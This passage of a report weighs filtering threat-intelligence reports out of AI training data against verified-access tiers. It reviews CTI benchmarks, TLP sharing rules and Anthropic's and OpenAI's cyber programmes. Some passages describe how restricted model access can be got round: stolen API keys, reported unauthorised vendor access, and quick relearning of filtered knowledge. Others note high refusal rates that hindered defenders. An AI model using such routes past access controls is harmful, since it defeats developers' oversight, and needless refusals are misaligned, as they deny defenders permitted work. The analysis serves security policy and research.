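The lead in exploits was temporary too. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, released at the start of September, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its *System Card* (2026). In summarizing those results, Anthropic didn't say whether it had again avoided cyber tasks, so it is unclear whether general progress closed the gap or the company changed its training.

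### What developers disclose about their filters

These documents contain no evidence that a developer has removed threat intelligence from its pretraining data. In its account of Opus 5, Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its methods of cleaning and filtering text, but doesn't name any subject it filtered out. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

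Their silence doesn't mean that the reports are still in the data. A filter for malware code or exploit instructions could unintentionally remove many of them, and the developer might not notice without testing for the loss. Publishing the filter's full rules would help people get text past it, so a developer could instead run the filter over a fixed public sample, such as every ATT&CK page and CISA advisory, and publish the share removed from each.

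## What threat intelligence benchmarks say about the cost of filtering

If a developer removed threat intelligence from a model's training data, defenders would want to know how much worse this made the model at their work. Researchers have tested models on that work since at least 2024. Nobody designed the tests to measure filtering, but some compare models with and without access to documents, which helps separate what a model must learn in training from what it can look up.

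### Five jobs and one worked example

The tests cover five main jobs: extracting indicators, mapping behaviour to ATT&CK techniques, working out which group or campaign an incident belongs to, drafting part of a report, and writing a rule that detects the attack in logs. For the invented PDF break-in, a model would list the file's hash, label the email as Spearphishing Attachment, suggest who sent it, explain the break-in to a reader, and write a rule that catches an office computer scanning dozens of others.

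Researchers have studied the job of mapping most. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a macro, a small program inside an Office document. The macro drops a script, which starts the Windows tool PowerShell to download another module. The correct labels are Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) and Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), which means bringing a tool in from outside.

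Suppose a model answers with T1059, Phishing, and Obfuscated Files or Information. One of its three answers is right, and it found one of the two correct labels:

precision = 1/3 ≈ 0.33

recall = 1/2 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × 0.33 × 0.50 / (0.33 + 0.50) ≈ 0.40

F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are. The phishing answer is an understandable mistake, because malicious macros usually arrive by email, but the sentence doesn't mention an email. A model can therefore report something the text doesn't support because it fits how attacks usually unfold.

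### CTIBench and its successors

Alam, Bhusal and colleagues published CTIBench, an early benchmark for threat intelligence, in 2024. It combined multiple-choice questions with four tasks: tracing a software flaw to its underlying weakness, rating its severity, extracting techniques, and attributing attacks to groups. Models could not look anything up. According to Ryan and colleagues, GPT-4 scored an F1 in the mid-0.30s on technique extraction, and a small Llama model scored about 0.15.

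Later tests are closer to what analysts do. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that analysts almost never choose a culprit from four options, so they built their test from the daily work of a threat intelligence team at a large technology company. One task was to decide which of 488 articles deserved an analyst's attention. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o kept 99 per cent of the worthwhile articles, but only 36 per cent of the articles it kept were worthwhile. It got 82 per cent of the indicators it extracted right, but only 28 per cent of the techniques it named.

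GPT-4o dates from 2024. Vasan and colleagues tested the most recent models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2, on 45 logs of malware running in a sandbox. The logs contained 1,472 indicators, and the models found between 25 and 31 per cent of them. Opus 4.8 was the most precise, with 78 per cent of its answers correct. GLM 5.2 found the most indicators, but only about half of its answers were correct. Recall was low partly because one behaviour could leave many nearly identical file paths, each of which counted as an indicator.

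The same models did much better on techniques, with an F1 of 0.71 to 0.72, compared with 0.16 for a public library of detection rules. They had evidently learned ATT&CK well, since they had no list of techniques to choose from and scored only slightly lower when they also had to name the correct sub-technique. Their mistakes came from misinterpreting the evidence. All three models missed masquerading, in which malware is disguised as something legitimate, in all 21 logs where it occurred. If a filter removed ATT&CK, a developer could supply its names and definitions in the prompt. It is harder to tell whether training on thousands of reports also makes a model better at interpreting evidence.

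In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) applied 29 extraction methods to 90 reports on three major attacks and combined the techniques found across all the reports on each attack. The highest F1 score was 78.6 per cent for the SolarWinds attack and 54.9 per cent for the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Most methods stopped improving after about 5 to 15 reports. Long, technical reports contributed the most, and a filter would be most likely to flag these. But the study varied the reports that the methods read during the test, not the ones they learned from.

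Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents write detection rules. In an isolated environment, the researchers carried out attacks based on 37 public reports and threat research posts, and recorded the logs. An agent had to find the relevant report, explore the logs and write a rule that detected the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.64 out of 1. The average across all models was 0.59 for attacks on Linux machines but only 0.28 for attacks on cloud services, which took several steps and left traces in different logs.

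### What a model can look up

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. If a model with retrieval performs equally well whether or not it learned the material in training, defenders with a good document collection would lose little from filtering.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CTIConnect*, compared ten models under three conditions. They answered from memory, with ordinary search, or with search adapted to the task. In the adapted version, the model first rewrote the question in the vocabulary of the catalogue it was searching, or split a passage into single actions and searched for each one. The average F1 scores were:

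| Task | Memory only | Ordinary search | Adapted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a known flaw to its type of weakness | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Match a general attack pattern to an ATT&CK technique | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Find the ATT&CK techniques in a passage from a report | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Find the weaknesses described in a passage | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Matching one catalogue to another is almost entirely lookup, so a model doesn't need to have memorised the answers. Search helped much less with finding techniques in a report, because the passage was already in the prompt and the difficult part was recognising which technique the analyst was describing.

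Ordinary search lowered GPT-5's score on that task from 0.83 to 0.74, because techniques it returned by mistake could end up in the answer. Adapted search raised the score to 0.90. When the search found the wrong documents, GPT-5 still scored 42 per cent and a small Llama model 18 per cent. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5's stored knowledge, but GPT-5 is also far more capable, so it may simply have been better at ignoring irrelevant text.

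Retrieval seemed to help more in the study by Ryan and colleagues, who labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached an F1 of 0.32 when it received the definitions of the five most relevant techniques. Without retrieval, its best score was 0.21, and the best score overall was 0.22. The study has no result for the Llama model with exactly the same prompt and no retrieval, so some of the improvement may have another cause.

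*CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the group behind *CTIConnect*, gives the best evidence that a model can work from supplied definitions. It splits the mapping job into stages. The model lists the attacker's actions, and a program finds the sentences that support each one. The model then proposes several techniques per action and checks each against those sentences and MITRE's official definition. On 150 complete reports, this raised GPT-4o's F1 from 58 to 87 per cent, and from 31 to 73 per cent for techniques that appeared in fewer than five reports.

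Results for other models were more mixed, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 improving from 65 to 71 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 68 to 62. The method still relies on stored knowledge, because the model has to propose a technique before it can check the definition. In a sample of 40 reports, GPT-4o's proposals included 97 per cent of the correct techniques. A model trained without text about intrusions might propose far fewer, and the definitions would not help with techniques it didn't propose.

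Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well five models wrote detection rules when they could no longer open the reports. Overall scores fell by 0.08 to 0.15, and the researchers conclude that the reports are essential. But much of that drop was automatic, because up to 0.125 of the score came from finding and explaining the right report. Opus 4.6 had earned about 0.10 that way in the main test, more than it lost without the reports. The quality of the rules fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

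The effect may have been small because the instructions already described the behaviour to detect. The models may also have memorised the public reports in training. If so, withholding the reports during the test would have removed little information, and a model never trained on them might do much worse. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Attribution poses a different problem, because a search for one of a group's names can miss reports that use another. On the *CTIConnect* task of profiling a group from several reports, a search system with a table of aliases raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.64. A filtered model would need such a table even more, and someone would have to keep it up to date. The benchmark didn't test models on this task from memory alone, so the results don't show how much they already knew about the groups.

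### Models trained further on security text

Another approach is to compare a general model with a version trained on more security text. Besides RedSage, such versions include Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, based on Llama 3.1, and *Minerva* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check.

Chen and colleagues directly compared GPT-4o before and after training it on their company's security data. Training raised the accuracy of its explanations of how incidents happened from 3.5 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. But when it searched for more sources on an incident, the number of pages it found with new information fell from 3.5 to 0.4. It also found slightly fewer techniques, and slightly fewer of those it named were correct.

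The trained model apparently wrote much better profiles of attackers too, with accuracy rising from 1.5 to 3.7. Those scores need checking, because the published figures for the trained GPT-4o match those for o3-mini, a different model, to within 0.001 on all six criteria. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. The improvement in explaining incidents doesn't have this problem, but the training data also included question answering, mapping exercises and writing database queries, so the model may have learned what the company's analysts like to read as well as facts about attacks.

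Haque and colleagues found no clear benefit from pretraining small classifiers on security text. They assumed a company would adopt defensive measures based on the techniques a classifier found, and measured what share of the measures needed against each attack this would cover. For the Log4j attack, SecureBERT and CySecBERT, both pretrained on security text, each covered 42 per cent. Two ordinary BERT versions, pretrained on general text, covered 42 and 47 per cent. After pretraining, all four learned the labelling task from the same examples, which may have mattered more than the text they were pretrained on.

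A specialised tool can also do some of the work. Crossman, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Multi-Label Hierarchical Classification Models for MITRE ATT&CK Text Tagging*, trained a simple classifier on about 11,500 sentences labelled by specialists at the bank JPMorganChase. It identified the correct tactic 82 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for GPT-4o. The training and test labels came from the same source, so the classifier could also learn the specialists' labelling habits, an opportunity GPT-4o did not have. A company could use such a classifier alongside a filtered model, but would still need access to reports to train the classifier.

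None of these comparisons measures what a model would lose if it had never read any reports, because the general models had probably read many before the extra training. If most of the benefit comes from the first thousand reports, adding more could make almost no difference even though removing every report would do serious damage.

### Why the scores don't measure the cost of filtering

One could try to estimate the cost by comparing models whose developers filtered their data with models whose developers did not. But models differ in so many other ways that the comparison would mean little. In the test by Ryan and colleagues, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model averaged an F1 of 0.02, while Google's smaller Gemma model averaged 0.13. Nothing in the study suggests that filtering caused this gap. Comparing scores from different benchmarks is no safer, as GPT-4o's results on technique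 mapping show:

| Test set | What GPT-4o read | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TRAM-Clean | Separate sentences, with the answers combined for each report | 0.13 |
| CyberThreat-Eval | Threat intelligence articles | 0.25 |
| CTI2TTP-Bench | Complete reports | 0.58 |
| CTIConnect | Passages from reports, without retrieval | 0.60 |

The figure for CyberThreat-Eval is calculated from the published precision and recall. The prompts and averaging methods also differed, but the model was GPT-4o each time. A filter that lowered F1 by 0.05 would be impossible to detect among differences this large.

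The test material may also have been in the models' training data. Ryan and colleagues took their sentences from public reports published between 2020 and early 2025. Cheng and colleagues checked *CTIConnect* by splitting the questions for most tasks into an older and a newer half, and found similar scores on both. This suggests that the age of the questions had little effect on scores, but they split each task at its middle date, so the sources for both halves could have been in a model's training data. Vasan and colleagues reduced the risk by running malware themselves and using the new logs, although the training data might still have included other material about the same malware.

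Annotators also disagree about the correct answers. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Ryan and colleagues report an average of 0.68, and 49 of their 114 techniques fell below their standard of 0.7. The annotators of CTI2TTP-Bench reached 0.76. TRAM, a widely used older dataset, had so many wrong and missing labels that the *CTI2TTP* researchers relabelled it before using it. Some techniques are also so similar that experts may reasonably disagree. Haque and colleagues examined a method that named 15 wrong techniques for SolarWinds, and 5 of them had definitions very close to those of correct ones. Label errors can hide a real difference between two models, or make a model look worse for disagreeing with a mistaken annotator.

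### An experiment that would measure it

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without threat intelligence reports. Doing so would require training from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology with models of 6.9 billion parameters. An academic group with enough computing power could do this with models of that size.

Four models would answer most of the question. They would have the same design, the same amount of training text and the same later training in following instructions, and would differ only in what their developers left out:

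| Model | Text left out |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No reports | Vendor reports, detailed advisories and emulation plans |
| No attack instructions | Only the actionable sentences in those documents |
| Control | The same amount of other security text |

The researchers would replace any text they removed with other text, so that every model trained on the same amount. The control is needed because a model might do worse simply from training on less security text, whether or not the missing text came from reports. All four models would keep ATT&CK, because otherwise the experiment couldn't separate the effect of losing the reports from the effect of losing the vocabulary for describing them. The researchers would also have to find and remove copies and detailed summaries of the reports in news articles and forums. They could check this by testing the models on facts that had appeared only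 in the removed documents.

The tests would cover all five jobs and use incidents that became public after the models' training data ended. Each model would do every task in three ways: from memory, with the right documents in the prompt, and with a search tool that it operates itself. The last two conditions need to be separate because a model that lacks background knowledge may not know what to search for. At least two experts would label each answer independently and record their disagreements.

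As a hypothetical example, suppose the full model scored 0.60 from memory and the model without reports 0.45, while with documents they scored 0.70 and 0.67. Filtering would lower the score by 0.15 without documents and by 0.03 with them, so supplying documents would close 80 per cent of the gap. Detecting a difference as small as 0.03 would take a large test. Opus 4.6's score in *CTI-REALM* had a standard error of 0.037 on 50 tasks. If other models' scores varied as much, two models would have to differ by about 0.10 before chance was an unlikely explanation. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take roughly 600 tasks, or fewer if both models did the same tasks and the researchers compared them task by task.

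The possible results would lead to different decisions:

| Model without reports, compared with the full model | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Worse from memory, equal with documents or search | Defenders could use a filtered model with a good library |
| Equal with the right documents, worse when it has to search | The library isn't enough, and someone must improve the search or choose the documents |
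| Worse in all three conditions | Reading reports teaches a model something that supplying them later doesn't replace |
| Equal in all three conditions | Either the reports add little, or the filter missed copies or the test was too weak to show the loss |

Filtering would probably hurt performance on some tasks more than others, and may affect indicator extraction least. If a model trained without the attack instructions did as well as one trained on the full reports, a developer could remove those instructions and keep the rest of each report.

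The researchers should also test how well each model attacks a practice network, with and without documents. If filtering reduced both defensive and offensive skill, a developer would have to weigh the harm to defenders against the added safety. If only defensive skill fell, filtering the reports would harm defenders without making the model safer. Supplying documents might restore offensive skill as well as defensive skill.

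A result from 6.9-billion-parameter models might not hold for much larger ones. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, larger models generally did better at technique mapping. Such models might make more use of the reports, or they might manage more easily without them. Repeating the experiment at a second size would show whether the gap grows or shrinks.

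## Sharing rules and verified access as models for what to release

If a developer filters threat intelligence out of a model's training data, all of the model's users lose that information, including defenders. Defenders, by contrast, share their own sensitive reports with a few trusted readers first and more people later. AI developers now do something similar with their most capable models.

### The labels of the Traffic Light Protocol

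The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) began in 1999 at a British government body responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, took charge of standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. Version 2.0, which FIRST has treated as authoritative since August 2022, has four labels, one of which, AMBER, has a stricter variant.

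| Label | Who may have the information | When a source would use it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people on a call | Acting on it could seriously harm the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Others must act on it, but even the recipient's clients should not see it |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | Others must act on it, but wider sharing could harm those involved |
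| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | It would help other defenders |
| CLEAR | Anyone | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the source of the information chooses its label and must make sure that recipients understand the rules. The source can also add further restrictions. Recipients need the source's explicit permission to share the information more widely than the label allows.

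TLP has no penalties of its own. Someone who leaks an AMBER report may not receive another, and could face legal consequences under a contract or an ISAC's membership terms. The labels also don't override the law. HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years* quotes FIRST as saying the labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public agency might have to release a document marked AMBER.

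The reasons for choosing RED or AMBER mostly concern harm to the organisations involved, and only the definition of CLEAR mentions misuse. A list of hashes could be RED because it reveals which bank the attackers broke into, while a detailed account of a common attack could be CLEAR.

### How a finding travels through an ISAC

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) passes threat intelligence between organisations in one sector, such as banks or hospitals. Suppose the company in the invented PDF break-in belongs to one.

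On the first day, the company tells two of the ISAC's analysts about the intrusion by phone and labels the information RED, because the intruders are still inside and a leak could alert them. A day later, it agrees to let the ISAC warn the other members. The analysts remove the company's name, the employee's email address and the names of internal machines. They also check that none of the listed addresses belongs to a service that innocent companies use. The notice is labelled AMBER and contains little more than the hash of the PDF, the command-and-control domain and the misspelt browser name.

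Other members search their logs, and two find the same domain. The ISAC now knows the group is targeting the whole sector, and readers would find it harder to guess which company reported the intrusion first. With that company's permission, the ISAC issues a GREEN version that members can pass to other defenders they work with. Some weeks later, when all three companies have removed the intruders, a security vendor publishes a CLEAR report with the order of the attackers' steps, their methods and some detection rules.

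In this example, the reports contain less information about the victims and more detail about the attack as the audience grows. The first notice was short because members needed something to search for that afternoon, and the full account took weeks to reconstruct. If the flaw were newly discovered, the investigators would probably also withhold the exploit request until a patch was available. Log4Shell has had a patch for years, so they would have no reason to withhold it.

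Outsiders seldom see the restricted versions, so real findings are hard to follow from start to finish. The APT1 report allows a partial comparison because Mandiant's paying customers already had the indicators. For the public release, Mandiant removed the domain names that identified victims but kept the group's scripts. The Volt Typhoon advisory similarly leaves out victims' details but keeps the commands, and neither omission would have hindered an imitator much.

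### The US sharing law and ISAC funding

A company that reports a break-in to its competitors or the government takes a legal risk. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk by limiting companies' liability, including under antitrust law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The act also exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests and limits the loss of legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explains. A TLP label provides none of these legal protections. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", which it defines broadly enough to include methods of attack as well as hashes and addresses.

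The act expired on 30 September 2025, and six weeks later Congress revived it until the end of January 2026. On 3 February, President Trump signed a second renewal that applied retroactively to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The protections now run until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to ban the government from pressuring social media companies.

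The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that the exchange of threat information between companies "may collapse" without the act, but so far it hasn't. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His experience suggests that sharing can survive a short lapse in the law, but it is little evidence about a long one, since the act was in force for most of that year and the February renewal was retroactive. Daniel also wants Congress to add definitions of AI-era terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

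Most ISACs live on members' dues. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, could offer free membership because the federal government helped pay for it (Washington Examiner, *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources*). CISA's agreement with the ISAC's parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), ended on the day the sharing act first expired (*CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments*), and the ISAC began charging fees. At first, the rules of one federal cybersecurity grant programme excluded membership fees that bundled in technical services. Governments can now use that programme's money to join (CIS, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*). A Senate bill from June would restore the direct funding (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program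 funding*).

The fees matter because these members have few security staff. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80 per cent of responding local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A town that drops out of its ISAC can still read the public reports, but it gets them weeks later, when many of the indicators are no longer useful.

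### What a label can tell a corpus builder

A developer who treated TLP labels as hazard ratings, and dropped any text with a more restrictive label than CLEAR, would remove almost nothing from public training data. Government advisories on the web usually carry the CLEAR label, and most vendor reports have no label but are public by their authors' choice. The Volt Typhoon advisory, which contains dozens of commands, would stay in the data.

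An analyst who labels a report CLEAR is also making a judgement about human readers. TLP 2.0 came out three months before ChatGPT, and an analyst labelling a report in 2022 would have pictured someone reading it, not a model training on it. Developers therefore can't tell from the label how much the model adds to what attackers can already read.

Labels are more useful for spotting leaks. If a document on the open web is marked AMBER, somebody may have posted it without permission, and a developer could reasonably leave it out or ask the source. The standard requires the label in the header and footer of every page, so a program can search for it. The program would need to ignore pages that only explain TLP and allow for documents that an agency released under a freedom-of-information law, which may still show their old marking.

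The label is easily lost, though. Software that extracts text for training often strips headers and footers, and a news article based on a leaked report won't reproduce them. Organisations also share indicators through automated feeds, and SOCRadar notes that TLP 2.0 defines no standard for these. A missing label therefore doesn't show that the source agreed to publication.

Labels also don't expire. An AMBER warning about an unpatched flaw may be harmless two years later, after everyone has installed the patch, but it stays AMBER unless the source relabels it. Developers who respected every old label would lose some text that is now safe. They could ask ISACs to release old notices in bulk, which would give a defensive model material that no public corpus contains. But ISACs would first have to check the notices for victims' details, which practitioners already find slow.

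An ISAC can send an AMBER notice only to its members, but a model trained on that notice may repeat it to any user. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict the whole model as tightly as the most sensitive document in its training data. Keeping restricted documents in a searchable library avoids the problem, because the software can check who is asking before it adds a document to the prompt. The technique-mapping tests suggest that a capable model would use such a library well, as long as the search finds the right documents.

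Even a single upload can conflict with TLP, because an analyst who pastes an AMBER+STRICT report into a hosted chatbot sends it to another company. The employer might argue that the AI developer only processes the text, as an email provider does. That argument is weaker if the developer keeps the text and its staff may read it, as is normal in Anthropic's programme for security professionals.

### Anthropic's three tiers

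In October 2026, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three access tiers. Approved users get the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards adjusted to their tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering | Penetration testing, adversary emulation, exploit development | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
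| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Someone working on the invented PDF break-in would need only the lowest tier to take the malware apart and write a rule to detect it. Reproducing the attack to test that rule would require the middle tier.

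Defense Access is fairly easy to get. An individual needs a paid account, government identification and perhaps a live photograph. An organisation supplies its registration details and attests that it meets security requirements. This is much more open than in April, when only about 40 organisations had access to an early version of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

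Red Team Access requires much more. A company with its own testers must show that it has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of the testers' skill. Testing firms can qualify with an industry accreditation, a recent credit for finding a flaw, or a comparable credential. Firms with none of these need at least two certified testers and proof of recent work.

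Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. According to an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, whether someone could compel it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A capable and honest team could therefore fail the review for reasons it can't change.

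Every participant must let Anthropic retain data to look for misuse, unless the organisation already has an exemption. By default, the programme also allows people to review material that automated checks have flagged. Retention and review can help Anthropic notice a customer who lied on the form, but they are also why an analyst should ask the source before uploading a restricted report.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

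OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and has changed the tiers several times since. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a more permissive version for a small group. The middle level covered malware analysis, reverse engineering and detection engineering. AlgeriaTech's summary put malware analysis and reverse engineering in the top tier, but OpenAI is the better source on its own programme.

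OpenAI illustrates the levels with a request for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw. On the ordinary model, the request either triggers a block or gets a safer substitute, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live website, which only the most permissive version will do. Trusted access still blocks stealing credentials, hiding, and keeping a foothold on a machine. All of these appear in MITRE's APT29 plan, so a team running that plan would probably need the top level.

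In August OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for specialised models that can validate exploits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) mentions high refusal rates among defenders as background to the change. According to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of the requests in one test of advanced cyber work, the version in Daybreak Blue about 2 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3 per cent. Blue gave its users almost no extra help with these requests, perhaps deliberately, since OpenAI reserves such work for Red. The figures don't measure how well Blue handles a suspicious file or a detection rule.

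The newest model is again the most restricted. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first only to a small number of approved customers, and trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

### Tiers or filtering?

Access tiers let a model keep knowledge that filtering its training data would remove. OpenAI writes that it didn't intend the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than the ordinary model, and trained it mainly to refuse less. Vetted users got help that other customers did not, from a model with roughly the same knowledge. If OpenAI had filtered that knowledge out of the training data, verified analysts and intruders would both have had a less capable model. Mistakes in setting up a tier are also easier to correct than mistakes in a filter.

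Under verified access, the model still contains the knowledge, so attackers could steal or extract it. The hacktivist who used stolen API keys for a month would have had whatever access the keys' owners had. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to the restricted Mythos Preview through a vendor, though it gives few details. Anthropic's rules seem designed for this risk. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and forbid long-lived API keys. Access tiers, like classifiers, offer no protection once anyone can download the weights, whereas an attacker would at least have to do some retraining to undo the filtering of training data.

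Verified access is a greater burden for small teams than for large ones. Malware analysis and detection rules require only an application form and better login security, which a town's only IT employee could probably manage. Access for adversary emulation is harder to get. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense wrote its short emulation plans for organisations without a red team, but Anthropic puts adversary emulation in a tier that expects applicants to have one. An organisation without a red team can hire a testing firm if it has the money, but the firm then needs separate approval to use the model for clients.

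An ISAC might be able to help towns that never apply for access themselves. Anthropic lets approved organisations run a managed service, in which their own staff use Claude and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. An ISAC that qualified could analyse malware for hundreds of towns, much as it already passes on warnings. Subsidies could also help. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). It is also working with the Center for Internet Security on a pilot for state and local governments. Both programmes are too new to have shown results, and a town that builds its defences around subsidised access will have a problem if the subsidy ends.

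Dependence on the vendor's judgement is harder to fix. Under TLP, the organisation that supplied the information decides who may see it, and knows what it would lose from a leak. With tiers, the AI developer decides, even about reports whose authors released them to everyone. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it warns approved users that they may still be blocked by mistake. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days. An incident response team can't wait that long mid-investigation, so relying on a single developer's model would be unwise.

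A developer could also combine the two approaches by filtering the attack instructions out of its general model and training a separate version on them for vetted defenders. RedSage shows that developers can add security text after the main phase of training. If filtered knowledge is as quick to restore as Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiment suggests, the second version would need little extra training. Quick relearning makes filtering a weak defence for downloadable models, but here it would help defenders. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way would match one trained on the reports from the start. The four-model experiment could test this by adding a fifth model.
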